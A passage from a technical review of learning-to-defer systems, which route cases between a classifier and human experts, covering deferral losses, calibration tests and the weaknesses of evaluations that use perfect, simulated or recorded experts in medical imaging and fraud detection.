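expert's chance of being right = e_d / (e_d + R).

The first line is the ordinary softmax over the classes, without the defer output. The second line has the same form, so it also stays between 0 and 1. The expert's chance of being right is higher than the classifier's exactly when e_d is larger than e_top. The loss is the sum of a log score for the class and a log score for whether the expert was right.

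Cao and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Their simulated experts were accurate on 20, 40 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy as a percentage, with estimates above 1 reduced to 1.

| Expert's accuracy on familiar classes | Number of familiar classes | Original loss | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
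|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 20 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| 94% | 40 | 9.22 | 6.81 | 6.58 |
| 94% | 60 | 11.10 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| 75% | 20 | 5.07 | 4.78 | 4.34 |
| 75% | 40 | 12.82 | 5.75 | 5.58 |
| 75% | 60 | 18.70 | 6.10 | 5.58 |

Both remedies matter most when the expert knows many classes. The difference between them is mostly small. One-vs-all did slightly better in the first row, but the asymmetric softmax had a clearer advantage in coverage. With the 94% expert who knew 60 classes, it kept 85% of cases, compared with 70% for one-vs-all and 40% for the original loss. All three systems had error rates between 18.7% and 19.6%, so the asymmetric softmax needed far less of the expert's time for about the same accuracy.

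### Two calibrations to test

A deferral system estimates the probability that a case is positive and the probability that the expert will be right, and each estimate needs its own calibration test. The first test is the standard one for classifiers. For the second, an analyst can take the cases where the system gives the expert an 80% chance of being right and check whether the expert matches the reference label on about 80% of them. The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is the same in both tests, except that "the expert was right" replaces "the case was positive" in the second.

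Testing a system's estimate of an expert's accuracy requires her own answer on each test case. A majority-vote label or a label distribution cannot replace it, because neither records which expert was right. A system with ten experts needs ten such tests. Each expert must also have answered cases that the system would decide itself, because her answers on deferred cases can show that the system overestimates her accuracy on those cases, but not that it underestimates her accuracy on the cases it keeps.

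Good calibration does not imply good deferral, or vice versa. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is 80% confident on a set of cases, and the system estimates that a radiologist has a 90% chance of being right on them, when she is actually right on only 75%. The system defers these cases to her and gets 5 fewer right per hundred than if it had used the classifier's answers. If both estimates were instead 10 points too high, the deferral decisions would be correct but the reported risks would be wrong.

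Neither test can detect a biased reference label. If the expert's own vote helped set the reference, her measured accuracy is inflated, and a system that learned that inflated accuracy would still pass a calibration test on the same labels.

### Confidence thresholds and trained routers

The simplest alternative is to defer whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, as in abstention. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses this as a baseline. Thresholding needs no expert data and works well if the expert is good at everything, but it doesn't account for the expert's weaknesses.

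A router can avoid that mistake by learning from the expert's record. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes a simple version for a small model that defers to a larger one. Each validation case gets a target of +1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. The router learns to predict this number from the small model's outputs. If the larger model's behaviour is hard to predict, the router may use little more than the small model's confidence. The same would happen with a radiologist whose mistakes had no visible connection to the image, since the best estimate of her accuracy would be the same for every case.

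A router decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one expert and no penalty for consulting the expert, the choice of router depends only on cases where either the classifier or the expert is right, but not both. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of cases and the expert on 85%, with independent errors. Exactly one of them is right on 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 22% of cases, so only about 220 of 1,000 expert predictions are useful for choosing a router.

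Adjusting the system after training also helps when the expert's time has a price. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) show in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that including a fixed price c in a joint loss can make the classifier worse, because it adds a term that pushes up the outputs for all classes, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 classes, the correct class is certain and the expert is sure to be wrong. Without a price, the best output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With c = 0.1, in the version of the loss they analyse, it is 0.10 for the correct class and about 0.01 for each of the others. The correct class still has the highest output, but by so little that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another.

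Two proposed methods account for a penalty c for deferring to the expert. The first trains the system without the penalty, then subtracts c from the estimated probability that the expert is right. A hospital could then change the penalty without retraining, but the method relies on good estimates of how likely the expert and the classifier each are to be right. The second method freezes the classifier and trains only the defer output, with the penalty included.

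In tests on photographs, the experts were networks trained on only some of the classes. Both methods did better than the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Subtracting the deferral penalty afterwards was slightly better on the photographs. Retraining the defer output was better on artificial data, where the classifier was too simple to give good probabilities. Thresholding confidence did much worse when the system deferred many cases, because it sent the experts photographs from classes they had not been trained on. It was far more competitive when the expert had been trained on every class.

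### A conformal method that needs fewer expert labels

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a deferral model. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels rather than a single answer. In the simplest version, an analyst takes some labelled cases and finds a cutoff such that, say, 95% of the correct labels have a probability above it. For a new case, the set contains every label with a probability above the cutoff. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the sets contain the correct label about 95% of the time.

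If the set for a new case has only one label, the classifier keeps the case. If the set has several, such as "melanoma" and "mole", the system gives the case to the expert who was most accurate on past cases where both the expert's answer and the correct label are in the set. A dermatologist who is poor overall but good at separating melanomas from moles can therefore get the case.

For HAM10000, the method used 840 labels per expert: 140 to measure the expert's accuracy and 700 to choose the error rate of the sets. The learned baselines used 8,000. For CIFAR-10H, the method used 1,500 and the learned baselines used 50,000. Bary and colleagues estimate that a learned system would need at least 11,400 labels per expert on CIFAR-10H to do reliably better.

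The HAM10000 experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. Across three classifiers, the conformal method was 89.6% to 90.8% accurate, and the best learned baseline 89.2% to 90.2%. However, the conformal method deferred 32% to 39% of cases, compared with 7% to 15% for the baseline. Bary and colleagues attribute the difference in deferral to the baseline's extra training, which raised its classifier's accuracy by 4 to 5 points. The conformal method saves labels, but may therefore require more expert work later.

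The method also assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases of the same class. A dermatologist who recognises obvious melanomas but misses faint ones gets a single accuracy figure for both. The 140 labels include 20 for each of the seven classes, so when a set contains two labels, each expert's accuracy is estimated from at most 40 past answers. For an expert who is right 85% of the time, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, and the highest of nine such estimates will often be partly due to luck. The system defers every case with more than one plausible label, without checking that the chosen expert is better than the classifier on that case. It relies on the overall error rate of the sets to strike a good balance.

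### Why adding experts can make a system worse

With several experts, the ideal rule sends a case to the expert most likely to be right, unless the classifier is more likely to be right. Liu and colleagues found that real systems get worse when experts are added, whereas an ideal system never would, because it could ignore the extra expert.

The usual extension of the joint loss to several experts adds a term for each expert who got the case right. The denominator of the best outputs then grows from 1 + q to 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9, its only rival has 0.1, and each expert is right 75% of the time. With one expert, the best outputs for the two classes are 0.51 and 0.06. With 20 experts, the denominator is 16 and the outputs are 0.056 and 0.006. The gap between the classes shrinks from 0.46 to 0.05, which makes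 the correct class harder to learn.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with simulated experts on different dog breeds. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. Their remedy, PiCCE, adds a term only for the expert with the highest current network output among those who got the case right. The sum in the denominator then becomes the chance that at least one expert is right, which cannot exceed 1. With PiCCE, error rates stayed between 41% and 43% however many experts there were.

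PiCCE is provably consistent if adding the best expert to any group always raises the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition can fail when the best expert is nearly a copy of another and a weaker expert is right on exactly the cases those two get wrong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so PiCCE may still be consistent in such cases.

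Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that PiCCE penalises experts for being right. The outputs add up to 1, so when one correct expert's output rises, those of the other correct experts fall. An expert whose output is slightly higher early on can stay ahead, and the network may never learn to use a rare specialist. In an artificial test of this problem, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right, while their own method chose the specialist with a probability of 0.994.

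Their method separates the two tasks. An ordinary softmax gives the class probabilities p_k, and each expert j has a separate output u_j between 0 and 1. With J experts, and t_j equal to 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

loss = −log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)].

The number λ sets the total weight of the experts' terms. The best outputs are the true class probabilities and each expert's true chance of being right. With one expert and λ = 1, the loss is the same as one that Narasimhan and colleagues had used for the case where consulting is free. The analysis for many experts is newer and includes a bound on how far the system's error rate can be from the ideal. The bound's constant does not grow with the number of experts as long as λ/J stays the same.

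Montreuil and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The table gives system accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |

PiCCE was stable here too, but less accurate than the classifier alone. The asymmetric softmax, which did well with one expert, got worse as experts were added. Its estimate for each expert depends on the class scores through R, so training on the experts' answers also changes the classifier, and this interference grows with the number of experts. The method with separate outputs was more accurate than the classifier alone by only about one percentage point. Both 2026 papers also test their methods on recorded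 human answers.

All of these losses assume that every expert has answered every training case, but few expert datasets are that complete. With separate outputs, an analyst could leave out the term for a missing answer, although Montreuil and colleagues leave incomplete data to later work. This would be safe if the answers were missing at random. But if a hospital's senior radiologist had read only the hardest X-rays, she would look worse than her colleagues, and the system might learn to send her fewer cases than it should.

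## Perfect, simulated and recorded experts in deferral tests

To compute system accuracy, researchers need an answer for every case the classifier defers. They can assume the expert is always right, write a program that answers in the expert's place, or replay answers a real expert gave earlier. This choice can make the same system look very useful or nearly useless.

### Referral curves for diabetic retinopathy

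Assuming a perfect expert makes sense if the aim is to test only the classifier. Doctors' accuracy varies between hospitals, and developers have little control over it. The assumption also removes the need for expert predictions, so a test can use tens of thousands of images with one label each.

Deferral tests usually use a referral curve. To draw one, the analyst ranks the test cases by the classifier's uncertainty, refers the most uncertain 10%, say, and scores the classifier on the rest, then repeats this at other referral rates. The curve rises if the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among its most uncertain cases, and stays flat if the system refers cases at random. The score excludes the referred cases, so the curve describes the combined system only if the doctor gets all of them right.

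Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, built such a test from 35,126 training and 53,576 test photographs of retinas. A specialist had graded each photograph, and the classifier had to predict whether it showed moderate or worse disease. They also tested the classifiers on APTOS, a set of photographs of a different population, taken in India with different equipment.

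They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. The simplest uses one network's output probability. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the photographs the classifier kept.

| Method | Original data: none referred | 30% referred | 50% referred | Indian data: none referred | 30% referred | 50% referred |
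|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 |

Without referral, the three methods were about one point apart on the original data. With half the photographs referred, the gap was more than six points, so the curve revealed a difference that accuracy alone had hidden. (Accuracy is a forgiving measure here. Only about 19% of the photographs show moderate or worse disease, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 81% of the time.)

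Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this work with a larger network, more methods and a second kind of shift. In their severity shift, the training photographs show at most moderate disease, and the 3,524 shifted test photographs show severe or proliferative disease. Because all of these test photographs show disease, a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 100% without referring any. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the photographs it kept when it referred about half, while a single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to reach the same accuracy.

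In the country shift, Band and colleagues took networks trained on American photographs and tested them on 2,929 Indian ones. This table gives the AUC on the kept photographs, in per cent. Mean-field variational inference, the last method, learns a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of a single value.

| Method | American data: none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred | Indian data: none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
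|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Before referral, all four methods had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods in the benchmark also exceeded the British health service's standard for automated screening (85% sensitivity and 80% specificity) on the Indian data. The referral curves show that most methods' uncertainty estimates did not transfer well, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the AUC and screening results. The method with the lowest AUC of the four on the American data performed best of them on the Indian data once the system referred half the cases.

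The single network's accuracy on the Indian photographs hardly changed as its AUC fell sharply. Accuracy was 86.2% without referral and 85.4% with 70% of the photographs referred. Suppose a network keeps 100 photographs and calls them all healthy, but 15 show disease. Its accuracy is 85%, but if the diseased photographs score no higher than the healthy ones, its AUC is 50%. Something like this may have happened here, and it would be dangerous in a clinic because no doctor would look at those 15 patients.

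In the 2019 benchmark, which used the same two populations, referring half of the Indian photographs raised the AUC of Monte Carlo dropout from 74.0% to 79.9%. In 2022, referring half lowered the AUC from 94.0% to 87.4%. The later network had a much higher AUC before referral, so whether referral helps after a shift seems to depend on the network as well as the population.

### What a perfect expert hides

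Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of all cases. It keeps 70% of them and is right on 95% of those. With a perfect expert, system accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.965.

Deferral raises accuracy from 0.900 to 0.965 if the expert is perfect, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. If the expert is right on only 80% of the deferred cases, accuracy rises to 0.905, a gain of 0.5 percentage points.

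The classifier's own accuracy on the deferred cases is (0.90 − 0.70 × 0.95) / 0.30, or about 78%. Deferral helps only if the expert does better than that on the same cases, which are the ones the classifier finds hard. Even a much higher average over all cases doesn't guarantee this.

The same calculation works for the retinopathy results. In the 2022 benchmark, Monte Carlo dropout was right on 90.9% of all the American photographs and 97.4% of the half it kept, so it would have been right on 84.4% of the half it referred. A perfect doctor would raise the system's accuracy to 98.7%, but a doctor who was right on 80% of the referred photographs would lower it to 88.7%, below the classifier's 90.9% alone. In the study by Krause and colleagues, individual retina specialists found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease.

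With a perfect expert, even random deferral raises system accuracy. If the 90% classifier deferred 30% of cases at random, system accuracy would be 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 = 0.93, so random deferral would account for nearly half of the 6.5-point gain. Referral curves avoid this problem because they score only the cases the classifier keeps. But neither measure can show when to stop deferring. If there is no penalty for using a perfect expert's time, the best policy is to defer every case, so the analyst has to fix the referral rate or set a penalty.

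At a fixed referral rate, an imperfect expert who is equally accurate on every case lowers every system's accuracy by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The ranking can change if the expert's accuracy depends on the case. Suppose two classifiers each keep 70% of cases and refer the rest to a doctor. The first is right on 95% of the cases it keeps but refers mostly blurred photographs, which the doctor reads correctly 70% of the time. The second is right on 94% of the cases it keeps and refers faint lesions, which she reads correctly 90% of the time. The first has the better referral curve, but its system accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 92.8% for the second.

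### Experts who know some classes and guess the rest

A simulated expert can make mistakes, and the researcher decides which ones. In the usual design, which Mozannar and Sontag used on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the expert is always right on some classes and guesses at random on the others. An expert who knows five of the ten classes is right on 55% of cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1).

This design is useful because the researcher knows what a good system should do. If the classifier is right on 90% of each class, a system that always recognised the expert's five classes would reach 95% accuracy by deferring only those. A system that scores much lower has failed to learn where the expert is strong. The researcher can also add experts, make their strengths overlap or give one a rare speciality, and see which loss fails. Few hospitals could provide 20 radiologists with the specific strengths that such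 tests require.

Simulated experts' mistakes follow simpler patterns than real experts' mistakes. Alves and colleagues object that a simulated expert's skill depends on at most one feature of the case, so the system never has to learn a subtle pattern. They also cite work arguing that people make more errors on harder cases, which a fixed error rate for each class does not capture.

This omission can make deferral appear to raise accuracy when it would actually lower it. The classifier in the earlier example is right on 95% of the 70 easy cases in every hundred and about 78% of the 30 hard ones. If a simulated expert is right on 90% of cases regardless of difficulty, giving her the hard cases raises system accuracy to 93.5%. A real expert might also average 90% but be right on 97% of the easy cases and 74% of the hard ones. Giving her the hard cases would lower system accuracy to 88.7%.

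Some researchers train a second model to act as the expert, as Verma and Nalisnick did for skin lesions. The model's errors vary with the case, but Alves and colleagues point out that two models with similar designs and much the same training data may agree unnaturally often. That would make the simulated expert less useful to the classifier than a person would be.

A simulation can also exaggerate the problem a method is meant to solve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, designed a deferral system for experts whose accuracy changes during a working session. For chest X-rays, they took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue and amplified it enough to distinguish the methods. Their system raised the average AUC from 0.792 with ordinary deferral to about 0.836. This is good evidence that the system can follow an expert who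 tires, but weak evidence of how much it would help in an actual radiology department, because the researchers chose how much the expert would tire.

### FiFAR's synthetic fraud analysts

FiFAR is the most elaborate attempt to make simulated experts realistic. Alves and colleagues built it because they knew of only two public datasets of real people's answers suitable for deferral to a team, both small. These were the re-read NIH chest X-rays and a set of tweets. FiFAR starts from a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, generated by a program that learned from real ones. Each application is labelled as fraudulent or not, and FiFAR adds the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. OpenL2D, its 2025 successor, also uses 50 synthetic fraud analysts.

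Each analyst's chance of error varies with the application. For an application with score s, it is

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − αs) and P(missed fraud) = σ(β₁ + αs),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The score s is a weighted sum of the application's features and, for some analysts, a fraud model's output. The weights differ between analysts. The numbers β₀ and β₁ set how often an analyst makes each kind of error, and α sets how strongly her errors depend on the application.

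For example, an analyst with β₀ = −3, β₁ = −0.5 and α = 1 raises a false alarm on 12% of honest applications with s = −1 and misses 18% of fraudulent ones. When s = 1, she raises a false alarm on 2% of honest applications and misses 62% of fraudulent ones. A deferral system could learn from her record that she is more suspicious of applications with s = −1 than of those with s = 1.

The 50 analysts fall into four groups. Standard analysts rely on the fraud model's output and, on average, about twelve features. The other groups are variations in which analysts depend on fewer features, follow the fraud model closely, or wrongly reject older customers more often. Alves and colleagues also limit how many applications each analyst can handle and make some analysts absent, which most deferral tests ignore. The training data contain only one analyst's decision per application, as a bank's records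 would, while the test data contain the decisions of all 50.

The experiment compared three ways of assigning the applications that the fraud model flags. The first gives them to available analysts at random. The other two predict each analyst's errors from past decisions. One assigns each application in turn to the analyst with the lowest expected loss, and the other finds the best assignment for a whole batch at once. The loss counts a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05. The table gives the total loss when analysts can take up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications and nobody is absent. The fraud model alone has a loss of 918.

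| Analysts on the team | Random assignment | Best analyst for each application in turn | Best assignment for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard only | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Few features only | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Follow the fraud model only | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Biased against older customers only | 712 | 712 | 682 |

With the mixed team, random assignment outperformed both methods that tried to learn who was good at what. With three of the four single-group teams, planning assignments for the whole batch worked best. Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts were easier to model because their decisions had simpler patterns or one dominant feature. They also suggest that the training data contained too few actual frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well.

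The table gives strong reason to test on more than one simulated team and to be wary of any ranking obtained from just one. A bank would need to know which of the five teams its own analysts resemble, and it could learn this only from their real decisions. Alves and colleagues likewise recommend using real predictions wherever researchers can get them, and synthetic experts otherwise. Their comparison leaves out the established deferral losses because none of them could handle a separate work limit for each analyst.

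### Recorded answers to CIFAR-10H photographs

Recorded answers reflect human behaviour that a simulator's author may overlook. People find some photographs harder than others, make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, and are less accurate at some times than at others. CIFAR-10H is the usual source of recorded answers, but each of its crowd workers labelled only 2% of the photographs, so researchers have to combine several people's answers to create an "expert" who labels them all.

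Mozannar and Sontag handled this by drawing one answer at random from all the answers to each photograph. The resulting expert, which they call simulated, is right on 95.2% of photographs on average, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Its errors reflect which photographs people find hard, but not any one person's habits, because each answer may come from a different worker.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) departs further from the recorded answers. It sorts the workers' answers into three groups, treats each group as an expert, and adds noise so that each expert is knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. An expert who is right on 95% of photographs in four classes and guesses on the other six would be 44% accurate overall, less than half as accurate as the workers. The paper also adds visual noise to the classifier's photographs to make consulting the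 experts worthwhile. This test is nearly as neat as a simulation, so its results belong with those from simulated experts.

The workers' high accuracy causes a different problem when researchers use their answers unaltered. In a comparison by Montreuil and colleagues, most classifiers were right on about 89% of CIFAR-10H photographs, so a system could do better than its classifier by deferring nearly everything to workers who are right 95% of the time. With a team of ten annotators, a loss that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025 produced a classifier that was right on only 7.7% of photographs, less than the 10% expected from random guessing. A system with such a classifier can be accurate only if it defers almost every case. On another dataset in the comparison, which covered forest types and used trained models as experts, a system trained with the same loss deferred 100% of cases. High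 system accuracy on CIFAR-10H is therefore weak evidence of good deferral unless researchers also report coverage and the classifier's own accuracy.

Mou and colleagues came closest to replaying individuals. They found nine CIFAR-10H workers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. For each of three workers whose accuracy drifted, they built a simulated expert whose chance of being right depended only on the worker's accuracy at that point in the session. They trained an ordinary deferral system and their own with these simulated experts, then tested both with the simulated experts and with the workers' 200 actual answers in their original order.

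| Worker | Gain over ordinary deferral, simulated answers | Gain over ordinary deferral, recorded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

The agreement between the simulated and recorded results is impressive because only the recorded answers depend on which photographs each worker found difficult, but the evidence is limited. With 200 answers per worker, the 95% interval for the first recorded gain runs from 1.7 to 6.0 points, and the third gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The simulated experts' accuracy curves also came from the same 200 answers that the researchers later replayed. If a worker's accuracy dropped late in the session partly by bad luck, the system learned that drop and was then tested on it. Testing on a second session by the same worker would be fairer.

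### Pathologists and mouse bones

Tests that use specialists' recorded answers are rarer. Liu and colleagues used MiceBone, microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone, and Chaoyang, the colon slides that three pathologists labelled. Both involve harder judgements than recognising everyday objects such as cats and trucks. Both also record who gave each answer, so a system can learn what a particular person is good at.

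Published accounts differ on who the MiceBone experts were. Liu and colleagues describe 79 professional annotators, with at most five per image, and take as their experts the eight who labelled the entire dataset. Taken literally, these figures are incompatible, because eight people labelling every image would give each image at least eight labels. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), which describes how the labels were collected, mentions only four workers, one of them a domain expert who supplied the reference images and oral explanations for the others. Until these accounts are reconciled, it would be unwise to treat MiceBone results as evidence of how deferral works with eight independent specialists.

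Chaoyang's weakness is that the tested experts helped to set the reference label. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) divides the slides into 4,160 training and 2,000 test images and takes the majority vote of the three pathologists as the truth. A system that sent every disputed image to a randomly chosen pathologist would be scored as correct on two thirds of those images, even if the majority was wrong each time.

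Liu and colleagues also simulated additional experts to vary the size of the team, and generated the experts' predictions independently. The results for these larger teams therefore depend partly on simulated experts. Independent errors also make a team look more useful than it would probably be. If five experts are each wrong on 20% of cases independently, all five are wrong on only 0.03% of cases, so a perfect router would almost never fail. Real pathologists who trained in the same way would all be wrong on the same case much more often.

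### The Collab-CXR study

Collab-CXR contains radiologists' readings with and without AI help, which allowed Sun and colleagues to compare two systems in a way that other datasets don't. In ordinary deferral, a router sends each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. Their version adds a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output. The AI stays fixed. They repeated the comparison on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, using real answers from unaided radiologists but simulating both the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best version of each system.

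| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | AI-assisted radiologists | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. With the third option, the system reached 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of decisions. The best router was a small network that predicted whether each option would be right. A router trained with a formal deferral loss reached at most 94.4%.

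The small network reached the same 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture" or "pleural effusion". Adding the X-ray image lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. A router with only the name as input must send every decision about a given finding to the same option, whatever the X-ray shows. A hospital could write this fixed division of labour down as a list. If such a router deferred 38.2% of decisions, it would save less work than that figure suggests, because a radiologist would still have to open every X-ray to check about 5 of the 14 findings.

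The gap between 92.0% and 97.5% is hard to explain. The ordinary router was also given the finding's name, so it would have been more accurate if the AI had been clearly better on some findings and the radiologists on others. Either it failed to learn 14 simple choices, or the AI and the unaided radiologists were about equally accurate on each finding. In the second case, AI-assisted radiologists must have been far better than both on some findings and far worse on others, since they averaged only 92.3%. For example, if the AI were right on 88% of decisions for half of the findings and 96% for the other half, the assisted radiologists would need about 99% on the first half and 86% on the second. Such large effects in both directions would be surprising. Sun and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that the ordinary router overfitted the small dataset of 324 X-rays.

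Rare findings may account for part of the result. If a finding is present in 3% of X-rays, always answering "no" is right 97% of the time. A router could score well by picking, for each rare finding, whichever option gives the fewest "yes" answers, while missing most of the patients who have the finding. Sun and colleagues don't report how always answering "no" would have scored, or what share of positive cases each system found. With these two figures, readers could tell whether the 97.5% reflects better diagnosis.

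The simulated AI may have helped ordinary deferral in a similar way on the other two datasets. Sun and colleagues made the AI's answers by flipping correct labels at random, at a rate that depended only on the finding. Suppose a finding is present in 5% of X-rays and the AI's answer is flipped 9% of the time. The AI's "no" answers are then right 99.5% of the time, but most of its "yes" answers are wrong. A router that defers every "yes" to a radiologist who is right on 90% of them reaches 98% accuracy without using the image. Ordinary deferral gained 4.0 points over the better of AI and radiologist on CheXpert and 1.3 on VinDr-CXR, but nothing on Collab-CXR, where the AI's mistakes were real. The datasets also differ in size, so the simulation may not fully explain these results.

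Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' recorded answers in the Collab-CXR test, so the expert in it is not an individual radiologist. Pooling keeps the real difference between aided and unaided reading. But the average of several readers' answers is usually more accurate than one reader's, because some of their mistakes cancel, so a hospital that deferred to a single radiologist should expect lower accuracy than the pooled figure.

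Learning to defer had already been evaluated on real medical data with human annotations when Sun and colleagues described their study as, to their knowledge, the first to do so. According to Alves and colleagues, a 2022 study by Hemmer and colleagues used the recorded answers of the 22 experts who had re-read the NIH chest X-rays. The earlier tests on Chaoyang also used pathologists' recorded answers. Sun and colleagues have a better claim to be the first to offer a router real readings made with AI help as a separate option.

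### Do rankings carry over from simulated to recorded experts?

The evidence so far suggests that large differences between methods often carry over from simulated to recorded experts, and that small ones may not. Mou and colleagues' system clearly beat ordinary deferral for two workers with both kinds of answer. In Montreuil and colleagues' comparison, the method with a separate output for each expert had the highest system accuracy with simulated experts on CIFAR-10 and with human annotators on CIFAR-10H. The accuracy of the asymmetric softmax's classifier fell in both tests as the team grew, from 83% with 8 simulated experts to 68% with 32, and from 89% with 5 human annotators to 47% with 20.

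All of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, which people classify almost perfectly. In the FiFAR results, the ranking of methods can change from one simulated team to another, so a simulated ranking can't hold for every real team. For radiologists, pathologists and fraud analysts, nobody seems to have compared a range of methods on both recorded experts and simulated copies of the same people.

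Such a comparison would settle the question, at least for one task:

1. Choose a dataset in which several experts answered the same cases and other people, or an independent test, supplied the reference labels.
2. Use part of each expert's answers to build simulated copies of her. The first copy would match only her overall accuracy, the next her accuracy on each class, and the last would also make more mistakes on the cases that she finds hard.
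3. Train every deferral method once with the recorded answers and once with each set of copies.
4. Score all of them on new cases with the experts' recorded answers, and check whether the methods that did best with the copies also do best with the people.

The test would need many cases. If exactly one of two systems is right on 10% of cases, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.2 points with 200 cases and 0.5 points with 4,374, the size of the re-read NIH set. That set could distinguish methods whose accuracies differ by a little over one point, provided each X-ray served as a test case once. It would be far too small to detect finer differences, such as those of at most 0.14 points between two versions of Mou and colleagues' system in the CIFAR-10 test with simulated experts.

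## How far a score extends beyond its cases and experts

Any benchmark score comes from a limited number of cases and experts. In a radiology benchmark, for example, different X-rays or radiologists would have given a different score, and readers need to know how different. Estimates of calibration error are also usually too high on small datasets.

### A perfectly calibrated classifier with an ECE of 5.6%

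Collab-CXR has 324 cases, so ten equal bins hold about 32 each. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier outputs 0.8 for every case in one bin. The observed share of positives there has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 32) ≈ 0.071.

The observed share in a bin may be above or below the predicted probability, but ECE uses only the size of the gap, so gaps in different bins can't cancel. If the error is roughly normal, the average gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error, which comes to 0.056 here. If the true rates in the ten bins run from 0.05 to 0.95, the ECE averages about 5.6% even though every probability is exactly right.

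This noise partly hides real miscalibration. If the classifier's output in that bin is 5 points too high, the measured gap averages 7.0 points, only 1.4 more than for the perfect classifier. With ten such bins, chance typically moves the ECE by about 1.5 points in either direction, so 324 cases are often too few to distinguish the two classifiers. If the true error is 10 points, the measured gap averages 10.5, a bias of only 0.5 points.

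With a fixed number of bins, the chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. Reducing it from 5.6 points to 1 would take about 10,000 cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that ECE is hard to compare between datasets of different sizes.

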